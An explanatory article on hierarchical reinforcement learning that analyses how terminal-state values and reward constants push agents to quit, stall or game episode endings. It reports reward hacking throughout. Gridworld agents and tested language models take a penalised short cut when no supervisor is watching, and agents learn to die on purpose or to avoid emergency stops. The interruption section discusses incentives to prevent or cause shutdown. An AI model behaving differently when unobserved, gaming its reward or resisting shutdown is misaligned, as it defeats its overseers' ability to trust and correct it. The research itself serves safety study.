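# Hierarchical reinforcement learning and agents that can influence their own termination

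## Levels of control and the three kinds of ending

Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the control of a long task between levels. An upper level chooses a skill or a subgoal, and a lower level carries it out through a series of small actions. When something ends that stretch of behaviour, the upper level chooses again. McGill University's lecture slides *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) use cooking dinner as an example. The top level includes choosing a recipe and getting the groceries, the middle level includes getting out a pot and stirring until smooth, and the bottom level consists of wrist and arm movements.

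Each subtask needs a rule for when it ends. In a recipe, "stir until smooth" includes that rule. A designer can write the rule or the agent can learn it, and in both cases the agent's behaviour affects when the subtask ends. A cook who gets credit for each finished step, and whose work nobody checks, has a reason to call a lumpy sauce smooth. Whether an artificial agent acquires a similar reason depends on exactly what ends and which rewards still count afterwards.

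### Reward, return and value

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a single level. At each time step the agent observes the *state* of its environment and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and emits a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking: a probability for each action in each state. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier, the set-up is a *Markov decision process*. The agent learns to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with distant ones counting for less:

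G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step adds 10 to the return, and the same reward ten steps later adds about 3.5.

The *value* of a state, V(s), is the agent's expected return from that state under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Learning methods rely heavily on this recursion. A reward at the end of a task first raises the value of the states just before the end, then of the states before those, and so on back to the start.

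Many tasks come in *episodes*, runs that end and then start again. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives two equivalent ways to handle the end of an episode. We can sum the rewards only up to the last step, or add a terminal state that always leads back to itself with zero reward. Either way, the terminal state has a value of 0.

All of this takes the reward as given, but a designer has to write it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grid environments, each with a reward function that the agent observes and a performance function that it never sees, which scores the behaviour the designers wanted. If the two functions differ, the environment poses a *specification problem*, meaning that the reward favours behaviour the designers did not intend. In one environment, a short cut to the goal crosses a tile that brings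 a punishment only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. The designers want the same behaviour in every episode, but an agent that takes the short cut whenever the supervisor is absent is correctly following its reward.

Capable language models still make the same mistake. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the gridworlds to text and tested four models without training them on the task. All four preferred the short cut whether or not the supervisor was there, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward but 13.39 on the hidden one. The prompts gave the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions but not the goal, so part of the gap could come from not knowing the task. Çağatan and Zhao checked this in a race-track world by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, and its hidden score rose from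 −9.06 to 21.96. A reasoning model from the same family reached 48.42 without that hint. On the race track, then, not knowing the goal explains much of the shortfall, but far from all of it.

A reward function can have the same defect. It may assign a sensible reward to every action and still give the agent more total reward for stopping at the wrong time or for continuing when it should stop.

### Options

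The standard formal description of a skill is the *option*, due to Sutton and colleagues. An option o has three parts:

- a start set I, the states in which the agent may begin it;
- a policy π, which picks the actions while it runs;
- a termination function β, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

Their example of a mobile robot docking with its battery charger shows how the parts fit together. The start set contains the states in which the charger is in sight. The policy steers the robot towards it. The termination function, β, equals 1 when the robot has docked or as soon as the charger drops out of view. The option can therefore end in success or failure, but β has the same value in both cases, and control is returned either way.

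In one cycle, the robot stands in a corridor with the charger in view, and the upper level chooses the docking option. The option's policy picks a movement, which takes the robot to a new state s′. The option then stops with probability β(s′). If it does not stop, the same policy picks the next movement from s′, and the process repeats. Once the option stops, the upper level chooses among the options whose start sets include the robot's current state. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, call this pattern call-and-return and describe it as the most widely used way of running options. A single action can also be treated as an option whose β is 1 everywhere, so the upper level can choose between long skills and single moves.

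A termination function that depends only on the current state cannot track how long an option has been running, but designers often want a skill to stop after a while. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow options whose rules depend on everything that has happened since the option began, which makes a timeout possible. Klissarov and colleagues mention a simpler substitute that needs no counter, in which the designer sets β to 1/H in every state instead of forcing a stop after H steps. With H = 20, the option has a 5 per cent chance of stopping at each step and lasts twenty steps on average.

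The upper level may choose an option that lasts three steps and then one that lasts forty. A decision problem whose actions vary in length like this is a *semi-Markov decision process*, and Sutton and colleagues proved that any Markov decision process, together with a fixed set of options that each run to their end, forms one. The reward for choosing an option is the discounted sum of all the rewards the agent collects while the option runs. If the option lasts k steps and stops in state s′, the value of s′ is weighted by γᵏ instead of γ. Suppose two options both lead to a state worth 10, with no reward on the way and γ = 0.9. An option that takes three steps is worth 7.29 to the upper level, and one that takes ten is worth 3.49. Discounting with γ below 1 therefore already gives the upper level a reason to prefer the faster option. Without discounting, it has no such reason unless the reward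 includes a penalty for time.

The theorem also requires the options to stay fixed. While the lower level is still learning, an option that starts in the same state may end in a different place from one week of training to the next, so the upper level has to plan with options whose outcomes can change.

The theory uses the *value on arrival* to describe what happens while an option is running. This is the value of entering state s′ while following option o.

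U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′, o)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′, o) V(s′)

Q(s′, o) is the expected return from continuing with o, and V(s′) is the expected return if o stops and the upper level chooses again. The value on arrival, U, is the average of the two, weighted by the chance of stopping, β. If continuing is worth 4 and a new choice is worth 10, then β = 0.2 gives 5.2 and β = 0.9 gives 9.4. The formula can also be written as U = Q + β(V − Q), which shows that the effect of stopping depends on the difference between V and Q. It includes no penalty for stopping itself, which matters once an agent learns β from its reward.

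### What the hierarchy is for

Klissarov and colleagues name three main benefits of working with levels. Exploration improves because the agent commits to a coherent stretch of behaviour, such as crossing a room, while an agent with one level switches erratically between actions. Credit assignment, the problem of working out which decisions led to a result, becomes easier because there are fewer decisions. The agent can also reuse a skill from one task in another.

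Sutton and colleagues showed how options speed up planning in a grid of four rooms. They gave the planner eight options, each of which takes the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its hallways. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with these options gave every cell an accurate value after two rounds of calculation. With single moves, accurate values spread by only one cell per round, so after two rounds most of the grid was still at its starting value of zero. When they put the goal in the middle of a room, the planner needed single moves as well, because an upper level that chooses only among options can only plan to stop where those options end, and these end only in hallways.

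Hierarchy also has drawbacks. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of an agent with a ready-made skill for opening doors, which may fail at a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. They also warn that finding a good hierarchy can take more data and computation than solving the problem without one. The case for hierarchy is strongest where a good decomposition already exists or will be reused across many tasks.

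### Who ends a subtask

The options framework does not specify where β comes from. Sutton and colleagues set it by hand in the four-rooms example, so that each hallway option is certain to continue inside its room and certain to stop outside it. Later systems train β on the task reward, which places the decision to stop in the lower level. Riemer, Liu and Tesauro (2018) did this in *Learning Abstract Options* for stacks of options several levels deep. In their system, an option can end only after every option beneath it has ended, so the lowest option can keep all the others from ending.

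The upper level can also decide when to end an option. Sutton and colleagues proposed that the agent compare, at every step, the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again, and drop the option when choosing again is worth more. With fixed options, this never does worse than letting each one run to its end. They call this interrupting an option, which can be confusing because safety researchers use "interruption" for a stop that a person or a supervising program imposes from outside. When the upper level drops an option, it causes only a subtask exit.

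In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell describe a scheme in which the designer writes a partial program and leaves gaps for learning to fill. Their machines have four kinds of internal state. Action states act on the environment, call states start another machine as a subroutine, choice states leave the next move to the learner, and stop states halt the machine and return control to its caller. One machine drives a robot along a hallway until it reaches an intersection or the hallway's end. When an obstacle blocks the way, the learner chooses between backing off and following the wall. The designer has fixed the conditions that end this machine, but the learner affects how soon they are met, since the wall-following routine fails on some obstacles and backing off can waste time. On a maze of about 3,600 states, a learner with these machines needed 270,000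 iterations to reach a level that ordinary learning reached after 9 million. Parr and Russell acknowledge that much of this gain reflects the knowledge that the designer put into the program.

The designer also controls the exit in MAXQ, which Dietterich introduced in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. Each subtask has a termination predicate, a yes-or-no test on the state, so in terms of options its β is always 0 or 1. In Dietterich's running example, a taxi on a five-by-five grid has to pick up a passenger and deliver them somewhere else. The reward is −1 for every action and +20 for a delivery. The whole task calls one subtask for getting the passenger and another for putting the passenger down, and both call a third for driving to a given place. The program keeps a stack of running subtasks, like subroutines in ordinary software, and removes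 a subtask when its test becomes true. In a MAXQ subtask, unlike in Parr and Russell's machines, the learner has to find the whole course of action. If a subtask can end in several ways, the designer may add a *pseudo-reward*, an extra reward that counts only inside the subtask, to make some exits better than others.

In feudal systems, higher levels set goals for lower ones. Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* divides a maze into quarters, each quarter into quarters again, and so on, with a "manager" for each region. A manager gives the level below a command such as "go south" and rewards it for obeying, whether or not obedience serves the manager's own task. Control returns to the manager only when the agent's position changes on the manager's coarse map, so the lower level ends its turn by crossing a border the designer drew. If it crosses the wrong border, control still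 returns to the manager, but the lower level gets no reward.

Some later goal-setting systems end each goal after a fixed number of steps. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents HIRO, a system in which the upper level names a state for the lower level to reach and issues a new goal every c steps. Neither level decides when the old goal ends, and by then the lower level may have reached it long ago or may still be far from it.

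In all of these designs, an agent can influence how a subtask ends, and so can have a stake in the ending, even when it doesn't control the stopping rule. A termination predicate specifies the states in which a subtask ends, but the agent's actions determine which of those states it enters and when. Dietterich's taxi could in principle circle the block indefinitely before picking anyone up, and only the penalty of 1 point per action makes that a bad idea. HIRO changes goals on a clock, so the lower level can't influence the timing, but its actions still affect the state it is in when the next goal arrives.

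### Subtask exit, episode ending and interruption

A robot that vacuums a flat might have an upper level that chooses among three options: clean the kitchen, clean the hall, or return to the charger. The robot earns a small reward for each patch of floor it cleans, and the run ends when it docks.

When the kitchen option stops, the robot makes a *subtask exit*, and the same agent goes on acting. It keeps the reward it has collected and can still earn more, since the hall is still dirty and it can return to the kitchen if it left too early. In the formula for value on arrival, β is 1, so the robot receives V(s′), the full value of choosing again from its current state. It gives up only the further reward that the kitchen option would have brought.

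Docking produces an *episode ending*. The robot keeps the reward it has earned, but no later reward counts. In the options framework, Sutton and colleagues set β to 1 for every option in the terminal state, so the end of the episode also ends whatever option is running. The formula is the same as at a subtask exit, but V(s′) is now 0. That is a poor outcome for a robot that could have gone on collecting reward in the hall, but a good one for a robot whose designer deducts a point for every second of running time and offers little for the cleaning.

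Suppose that a child crawls into the robot's path and a parent presses the off switch. This is an *interruption*, because no option's β produced it and the robot did not reach the end of its task. What the robot loses depends on how the training program records the event, and there is no natural default. If shutdown means a return of 0 from then on, it counts like an episode ending. Leike and colleagues point out that unless the agent expects exactly zero future reward, it can gain either by preventing the shutdown or by causing it. In their own off-switch world, an interrupted agent instead has to stay in its cell and keeps losing 1 point per step until the episode runs out, which is worse than a plain ending. A third possibility, which they credit to Orseau and Armstrong, is to override the agent's actions for a time and let the episode continue. The robot can then still earn later reward,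 much as it can after a subtask exit.

An onlooker would see the same thing in each of these cases, a vacuum cleaner that stops moving on a kitchen floor. The cases differ in which later rewards the training program is written to include in the sum.

What counts as an ending can also differ between levels of the same agent. In MAXQ, a subtask's value is the sum of rewards only up to the point where the subtask reaches one of its terminal states. The value of the taxi's driving subtask, taken alone, includes the penalty for each move but not the 20 points for a later delivery. For a lower level that learns from this sum, leaving the subtask is mathematically the same as the end of an episode, even though the agent continues and the level above still counts the delivery. By contrast, an option that learns from the value on arrival, V(s′), takes into account the rewards expected after the exit.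 Experiments on single-level agents that end their own episodes are therefore relevant to subtasks too, but only by inference from the shared arithmetic, and only where the lower level's reward stops at the exit.

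## When an agent can end its own episode

Suppose an agent has an action that ends the episode immediately and gives no reward. The value of that action is 0, because terminal states have a value of 0 by convention. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, still follows this convention. The agent therefore gains by quitting exactly when the best return it can expect from continuing is negative, even if the designer never specified a reward for quitting.

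As with the vacuum-cleaning robot, whether 0 is a good result depends on the other rewards. Designers often give a small negative reward for each step to make the agent hurry, or a small positive one to keep a robot upright. This choice determines whether quitting is attractive, even though the designers may not be thinking about quitting when they make it.

### What a constant reward does

Take a task that needs 15 steps and pays 10 on the last one, with a discount factor of 0.99. The agent can finish the task, quit at once for 0, or stall, which here means carrying on forever without finishing or quitting. Now add the same constant c to the reward for every step. From the constant alone, a run that ends after T steps collects

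c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

This comes to about 14c over 15 steps and c/(1 − γ), or 100c, over a run that never ends. The 10 points arrive on the fifteenth step, so they are worth about 8.7 at the start.

| Constant per step | Quit at once | Finish in 15 steps | Stall forever | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −5.3 | −100 | quit |
| 0 | 0 | 8.7 | 0 | finish |
| +1 | 0 | 22.7 | 100 | stall |

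The task is the same in every row. The agent finishes it only if the constant is between about −0.62 and +0.10. The upper limit is low because an agent that stalls collects the constant forever. At +1 per step, finishing would beat stalling only if the reward for finishing were more than 99 points, and here it is 10.

Adding a constant to every reward does not change how policies compare when all runs have the same length, or when no run ever ends, because every policy then collects the same total from the constant. This familiar rule fails when the agent's actions affect the length, but it holds again if we keep adding the constant after the episode ends. If −1 is added to the reward at every step, including the endless steps after the end, quitting is worth −100 and finishing about −91.3. Finishing is ahead by 8.7, the same margin as without the constant.

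Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version for deterministic tasks that give the same reward r on every step. The break-even value of the terminal state is r/(1 − γ). The agent does best to prolong the run if the terminal state is worth less than that, and to cut the run short if it is worth more. For the example's rewards of +1 and −1, the break-even values are 100 and −100, both far from the conventional terminal value of 0.

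The sign of the reward doesn't always predict whether an agent will end its episode, though. Yin and colleagues also give an example with two ordinary states and an exit. Moving from the first state to the second gives a reward of −1, moving back gives γ, and leaving from the second state gives −1. At γ = 0.99, each lap loses 0.01 points, so an agent that circles forever has an undiscounted total of minus infinity. But its discounted return from the first state is −1, compared with −1.99 for walking to the exit. The agent circles because discounting shrinks the losses from later laps, while exiting loses a full point on the second step. We therefore have to compare the total value of continuing with the total value of ending, including any losses on the way to the end.

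### Agents that quit and agents that stall

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, tested the effect of adding a constant to or subtracting it from every reward. One of the tasks was to balance a double pendulum on a cart. The original reward was positive on every step, and subtracting 10 made it negative on every step. With the terminal state's value set to the usual 0, this change lowered the average score in one simulator from 8,662 to 35.5 with one learning algorithm and from 5,501 to 35.6 with another. The agents kept repeating the same early failure. In a reaching task, where the better ending is a success, the harm came from adding 10 to every reward, which lowered one algorithm's score from −6.3 to −15.2.

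Kobayashi then trained a real robot, a chain of five actuators hanging from a bar, to swing with all its joints moving together. The reward was always negative, and the training program ended the episode as a failure if any motor drew more than 1 ampere. When the end of an episode was assigned a value of 0, the robot learned to reach that failure as fast as possible. Kobayashi ran only three trials per method, but this result is expected, because when every reward is negative, a shorter episode gives a higher total.

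An agent can acquire the same bias even when nobody writes a reward by hand. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's actions from the learner's. It outputs D, the estimated probability that an action came from the expert, and the learner's reward increases with D. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, examined two common ways to turn D into a reward. The formula −log(1 − D) is never negative, so extra steps add to the total reward and produce *survival bias*. With log D, which is never positive, extra steps reduce the total, producing *termination bias*. Either formula can look harmless because both give higher rewards for more expert-like actions.

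Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with an expert that walks from a first state to a second and then to the goal. Under the positive formula, a well-trained discriminator gives a reward of 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the last, and about 0 for stepping back, which the expert never does. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns a return of about 0.77. A learner that steps back once and repeats the first move before going to the goal earns more, about 1.06, because it is rewarded twice for imitating the expert's first move.

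The bias can also make a method look better than it is. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5 and so carried no information about the expert. The agent still scored about 1,000, which was a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly scored. It had learned to stay up because it received a constant positive reward. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned anything from an expert.

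*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair designed to separate the two biases. In both, an agent can alternate between two states until a limit of ten steps, or leave early for a terminal state. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave. Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of the same imitation algorithm with 15 random seeds each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, and the third showed the opposite pattern. A researcher who tested only one implementation on one task could therefore have concluded either that the algorithm matches the expert or that it does worse than random, depending on which they chose.

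They also tested a method that learns a reward from comparisons between short clips of behaviour, and it failed in a different way. The clips all had the same length and every step gave the same reward, so every comparison was a tie and the method could not learn whether a longer episode was better. The learned reward stayed at its random starting values, and the agent performed like an expert in some runs and like a random policy in others.

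An older and better-known case has a different cause. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player earns points by eating birdseed while a coyote gives chase. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learned to die on purpose at a precise moment on level 1. The game then made them repeat part of the level, which they had mastered and where they earned more than they could on level 2. Dying was therefore worth more than 0 and more than progressing. This was only true because the agents were weak at level 2, which takes a long time to master. A player who did well there would have no such reason to die. Losing a life in this game is more like a subtask exit than the end of an episode, because the same agent goes on collecting points.

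These agents were small and most of the results are old, but the arithmetic still applies, and a stronger learner should be better at finding the highest-reward policy even when that policy is to quit. Designers are still working around the effect. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025), on learning ventilator settings from patient records, considers moving a reward for ventilator-free days from the end of the episode to every step. It notes that such a move typically makes the agent prefer longer episodes. This reward avoids the problem because it falls to zero as the episode approaches its maximum length. The reward based on mortality doesn't fall in that way, so it was unsuitable for use at every step.

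### Death in universal agents

A theoretical version of the argument concerns AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. The probabilities it assigns to possible observations can sum to less than 1. After some action, for example, it might assign 0.7 to one observation and 0.2 to another, leaving 0.1 unassigned.

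In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that no observation arrives. The agent chooses each action in response to its latest observation, so if none arrives it can never act again. They call this death. They prove that every policy has the same value under this interpretation as in an ordinary environment where the missing probability leads to a permanent state with a reward of 0. Death therefore has a value of 0, like the end of an episode, even though the theory has no episodes and no explicit reward for dying.

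Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its true environment, where death has a value of 0. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided that some other action has a nonzero value, which must then be positive. If rewards are always negative, the agent chooses certain immediate death whenever it can, because every other action has a negative value. Changing the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore makes death the best possible outcome instead of the worst.

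AIXI, the learning agent, becomes more confident that its environment is safe each time it survives a risk, because it can never observe its own death, the one event that would count against this belief. Martin and colleagues proved that its estimated chance of dying on the course it follows shrinks to 0 in the long run, even if the true chance does not. It may still expect to die from an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff.

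They tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was able to, but they acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous. (Whether an agent lets other people stop it is a separate matter.) They also warn that real agents may behave differently from these incomputable ones. The theorems establish only what maximises expected reward, and a trained agent may not have found the maximum. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses the interpretation of missing probability as death while studying a wider class of goals for incomputable agents.

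### Giving the end a value of its own

If the problem comes from giving the terminal state a value of zero, one remedy is to change that value. Yin and colleagues tune it, setting it lower when rewards are positive and higher when they are negative. In their two-state example, a terminal value of 2/γ, or about 2.02, is enough to make leaving the best choice.

Choosing the terminal value is harder when rewards vary. For tasks with only negative rewards, one theorem gives a value that guarantees that the agent won't adopt the worst possible policy. The formula has γ raised to the number of states (less one) in its denominator, so the value grows exponentially with the number of states. In a deterministic task with 500 states, rewards between −2 and −1 and γ = 0.99, the value is about 15,000. A smaller value may well work, but the theorem doesn't give one.

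A more basic limit of this remedy is that it corrects a distortion from discounting but not a reward that was wrong to begin with. Yin and colleagues want the policy that is optimal under discounting to also maximise the undiscounted sum of the same rewards. If a designer gives a reward of +1 per step in a task that the agent ought to finish, the undiscounted sum also favours stalling. Their method would then lower the value of ending the episode and make the agent stall more reliably.

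Kostrikov and colleagues use the expert's demonstrations to learn how much reward ending an episode should bring. They add the self-repeating terminal state described earlier, known as an *absorbing state*, and mark it with a flag in the discriminator's input. The discriminator then gives that state a reward like any other. Ending becomes attractive if the expert's demonstrations end and the learner's do not, and ending early becomes unattractive if the expert keeps going. They tested this with human demonstrations on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block quickly. The agent quickly picked up the task with the learned reward, but failed completely with the positive formula and no reward for the absorbing state, even with 600 demonstrations.

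Kobayashi's remedy needs no demonstrations. The learning program sets the value of ending an episode below its estimate for continuing, and narrows the gap if the agent's situation seems to have settled. On the pendulum with negative rewards, this raised the score from 35.5 to 8,132 with one algorithm, and it was the only method tested that got the real robot to swing properly. But it lowers the value of successful endings as well as failures, so an agent may keep exploring after it has found a good ending. In one version of the reaching task, the score was −11.4 with this method and −8.6 when endings were simply valued at zero.

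A value of 0 is sometimes the right choice for the end of an episode. Some schemes give the agent bonuses for changes in a score assigned to each state, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits Grzes with setting that score to 0 when the episode ends.

### Fixed lengths and time limits

A designer can also take away the agent's control over episode length. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, adding a constant to the reward at each step changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so it can't favour quitting or stalling. An agent that reaches the goal early waits there until the episode ends.

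Fixed episode lengths also stop discounting from favouring quick successes over more likely ones. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that receive 1 for success and 0 for failure. If episodes can end early and γ = 0.99, an 80 per cent chance of success at step 10 is worth about 0.72, while a 90 per cent chance at step 40 is worth about 0.60. With a fixed length, every success is discounted equally, so the agent maximises its chance of succeeding. Setting γ to 1 also removes the preference for quick successes.

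Fixed episode lengths have practical drawbacks. A robot that has fallen over can't usefully continue, and letting it thrash about for another 900 steps wastes time and may break it. An agent may also learn to exploit the deadline. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) describe a two-state game in which jumping earns a reward of 1 but lands the agent in a trap where it loses 1 on every later step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, so that the episode ends before the first penalty. They found similar behaviour in Hopper, where an agent that could see how much time was left learned to throw itself forward just before the end of a 300-step episode, which they call a "photo finish". It gained some distance, and the fall that would have followed didn't reduce its reward because the episode was already over.

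Whether this is a fault depends on the task. Lunging at the finish line makes sense for a sprinter but not for a delivery robot. Pardo and colleagues therefore distinguish two uses of a time limit. If the limit is part of the task, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input, because the same state can be worth a lot with 200 steps left and almost nothing with two. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the learning program should add the estimated value of the state where time ran out, as it would after any other step, instead of treating the time-out as an ending.

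The difference can be large. Suppose a robot is walking well when the time limit ends the episode, its last step earned a reward of 1, and the agent estimates the value of the rest of the walk at 50. The last step is worth 1 if the stop is treated as a true ending, but 1 + 0.99 × 50, or 50.5, if it is treated as a time-out. Pardo and colleagues used the time-out treatment to train Hopper agents on 200-step episodes, one of which could then hop for at least a million steps. An agent that could not see the time and trained without discounting learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying alive.

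*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes separating true endings from time-outs as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience. The distinction is still easy to get wrong when something other than a time limit stops the run. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert can trigger an emergency stop while a policy is being fine-tuned. In one experiment the added reward was zero throughout, so nothing explicitly penalised a stop. Recording each stop as a true ending still made the policy put avoiding stops ahead of everything else, and its success rate at the task collapsed. This happened because ending the episode cut off all the other terms in the objective. The problem was fixed by treating stops like time-outs, so that the episode ended but the estimated value of the next state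 still counted.

That remedy relies on a good estimate, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states to give the agent enough experience of the states where time might run out. The remedy is also wrong for real failures. When Kobayashi's swinging robot treated an overcurrent as if the run could continue, it kept repeating the failure, because the reward didn't depend on current and the ending no longer gave the robot any information.

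### Endings with different meanings

This becomes harder when an episode can end in several ways and only some are good. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) uses a grid world with four coloured doors. Opening any door ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. An agent that loses reward on every step has a reason to open the nearest door. A learned reward for the absorbing state doesn't necessarily help, because all four doors lead to the same absorbing state. The expert always ends its episodes, so the discriminator learns to reward ending, whichever door the agent used.

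In tests by Jena and colleagues, an agent with a shared absorbing state opened the red door in 26 per cent of runs, about as often as if it had picked a door at random. It did better in a world where it had to open a red door before a blue one (70 per cent) and in one where it had to reach a goal without touching lava (76 per cent). They used their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm, so the original may perform better than these figures.

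They propose a *neutral reward*, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when an action looks more like the expert's than the learner's and negative when it looks less so. To see why this might work, suppose a perfect discriminator gives +R for an expert action and −R for any other. An agent that loops has to keep taking non-expert actions, whose penalties cancel what it gains in between. An agent that ends the episode early with a non-expert action receives −R on its last step, where the expert would have earned +R. Neither agent can earn a higher return than the expert. With the positive formula and a perfect discriminator, looping earns a higher return than the expert whenever γ is above about 0.62, which includes nearly every discount factor used in practice.

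Agents given the neutral reward succeeded in 97, 91 and 97 per cent of runs in the three worlds, compared with 93, 83 and 85 per cent for agents given the always-negative formula. The improvement was modest and is based on three random seeds with 20 recorded runs each. Agents given the always-positive formula never succeeded in any world.

Kostrikov and colleagues had already found a weakness in a reward of the same form, which can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions, so nearly all the rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode before it learns anything else. The proof by Jena and colleagues assumes a perfect discriminator that rewards each correct action from the start, and their experiments cover tasks the agent must complete, not tasks where it must survive. A reward that can take either sign therefore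 removes the bias built into the formula, but the rewards an agent receives may still be mostly positive or mostly negative for long enough to affect what it learns.

If a program can recognise success, a designer can reward successful and failed endings differently. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) trains a policy to solve an optimisation problem with as few calls as possible to a computationally intensive simulator. Each call subtracts 1 point and other steps subtract nothing, so a policy that never called the simulator would get a perfect score of 0 without solving anything. To prevent this, the paper adds a penalty to every ending except success, set so that any failure scores one point less than the lowest-scoring success. With a budget of ten calls, a success that uses all ten scores −10. A run that times out after three calls has lost 3 points and receives a penalty of 8, for a total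 of −11. A run that gives up early also scores −11. This method requires a known limit on how many points a successful run can lose and a reliable test for whether the agent has reached the target.

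## Subtasks whose exits are fixed by the designer

One exit of a subtask can also be better than another because of what the agent still has to do afterwards. Suppose a robot must leave a room and reach a goal elsewhere in the building. It loses 1 point per step, without discounting. The left door is 3 steps away and leaves 10 more steps to the goal, while the right door is 5 steps away and leaves 2. The trip takes 13 steps by the left door and 7 by the right, so the robot should go right.

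A designer now splits the trip into two subtasks, leaving the room and walking to the goal. The first ends at either door, and its score is the reward collected up to that point. Leaving by the left door scores −3 and leaving by the right door scores −5, so the robot learns to go left, even though the whole trip then scores 6 points lower than it would by the right door. The learning algorithm works correctly, and a penalty of 1 per step is a sensible reward for the whole trip. The mistake is that the first subtask's score leaves out the steps between the door and the goal.

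### How MAXQ divides up the value

MAXQ, the method behind the taxi example, makes it easy to see where the missing information goes. Dietterich splits the value of each choice into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here i is the subtask that makes the choice, s is the current state, and a is either a single action or another subtask. V(a, s) is the expected reward while a runs, and C(i, s, a), the *completion value*, is the expected reward from the end of a to the end of i. If the taxi is one move from its passenger and the destination is seven moves further on, getting the passenger takes one move and a pickup, so V is −2. The delivery takes seven moves and a putdown and earns 20 points, so C is 12. The value of getting the passenger at the top level is V + C = 10.

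Leaving the room by the left door has a V of −3 and a completion value, C, of −10 at the top level. This C is correct, but it belongs to the top level, so the robot doesn't use it inside the room, where it picks its moves by comparing −3 with −5. The top level can't use C to choose a door either, because it has only one subtask for leaving the room.

Dietterich distinguishes two standards for the behaviour of a whole hierarchy. It is *hierarchically optimal* if no other behaviour that the hierarchy allows earns more reward. It is *recursively optimal* if each subtask does best on its own terms, given how the subtasks beneath it behave. In the example, going left is recursively optimal and going right is hierarchically optimal. Dietterich proved that MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy, so more training will not change the robot's choice. (Even a hierarchically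 optimal policy can fall short of the best one, if the designer's hierarchy rules the best one out.)

### Setting the exit values by hand

A designer can correct the choice with a pseudo-reward, which counts only inside the subtask. If the left exit has a pseudo-reward of p and the right exit has none, going left scores −3 + p and going right still scores −5. The robot goes right when p is below −2, so a pseudo-reward of −1 does not change its choice.

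Any value below −2 works from this starting point, but conditions can change. The robot might start 1 step from the left door and 7 from the right door. Boxes might block the direct way to the right door, so that getting there takes 20 steps. Or the goal might move, so that it is 2 steps from the left door and 10 from the right. Each cell below gives the door the subtask picks and the total length of the trip.

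| Pseudo-reward on left exit | Original start | Start beside left door | Boxes in the way | Goal moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left, 13 | left, 11 | left, 13 | left, 5 |
| −3 | right, 7 | left, 11 | left, 13 | right, 15 |
| −8 | right, 7 | right, 9 | left, 13 | right, 15 |
| −100 | right, 7 | right, 9 | right, 22 | right, 15 |
| Best possible | right, 7 | right, 9 | left, 13 | left, 5 |

A pseudo-reward of −3 is too weak when the robot starts beside the left door, and −100 is so strong that the robot takes 20 steps around the boxes to avoid the nearer exit. With the goal in its original place, −8 would be correct from any starting point, because the robot still has 10 points to lose after the left door and 2 after the right, a difference of 8. To set the pseudo-rewards exactly, then, the designer has to know the best return available from each exit, which is much of what the agent was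 supposed to learn. When the goal moves, every penalty that corrected the original choice, including −8, makes the trip three times as long as necessary, while the robot happens to take the shortest route if there is no penalty.

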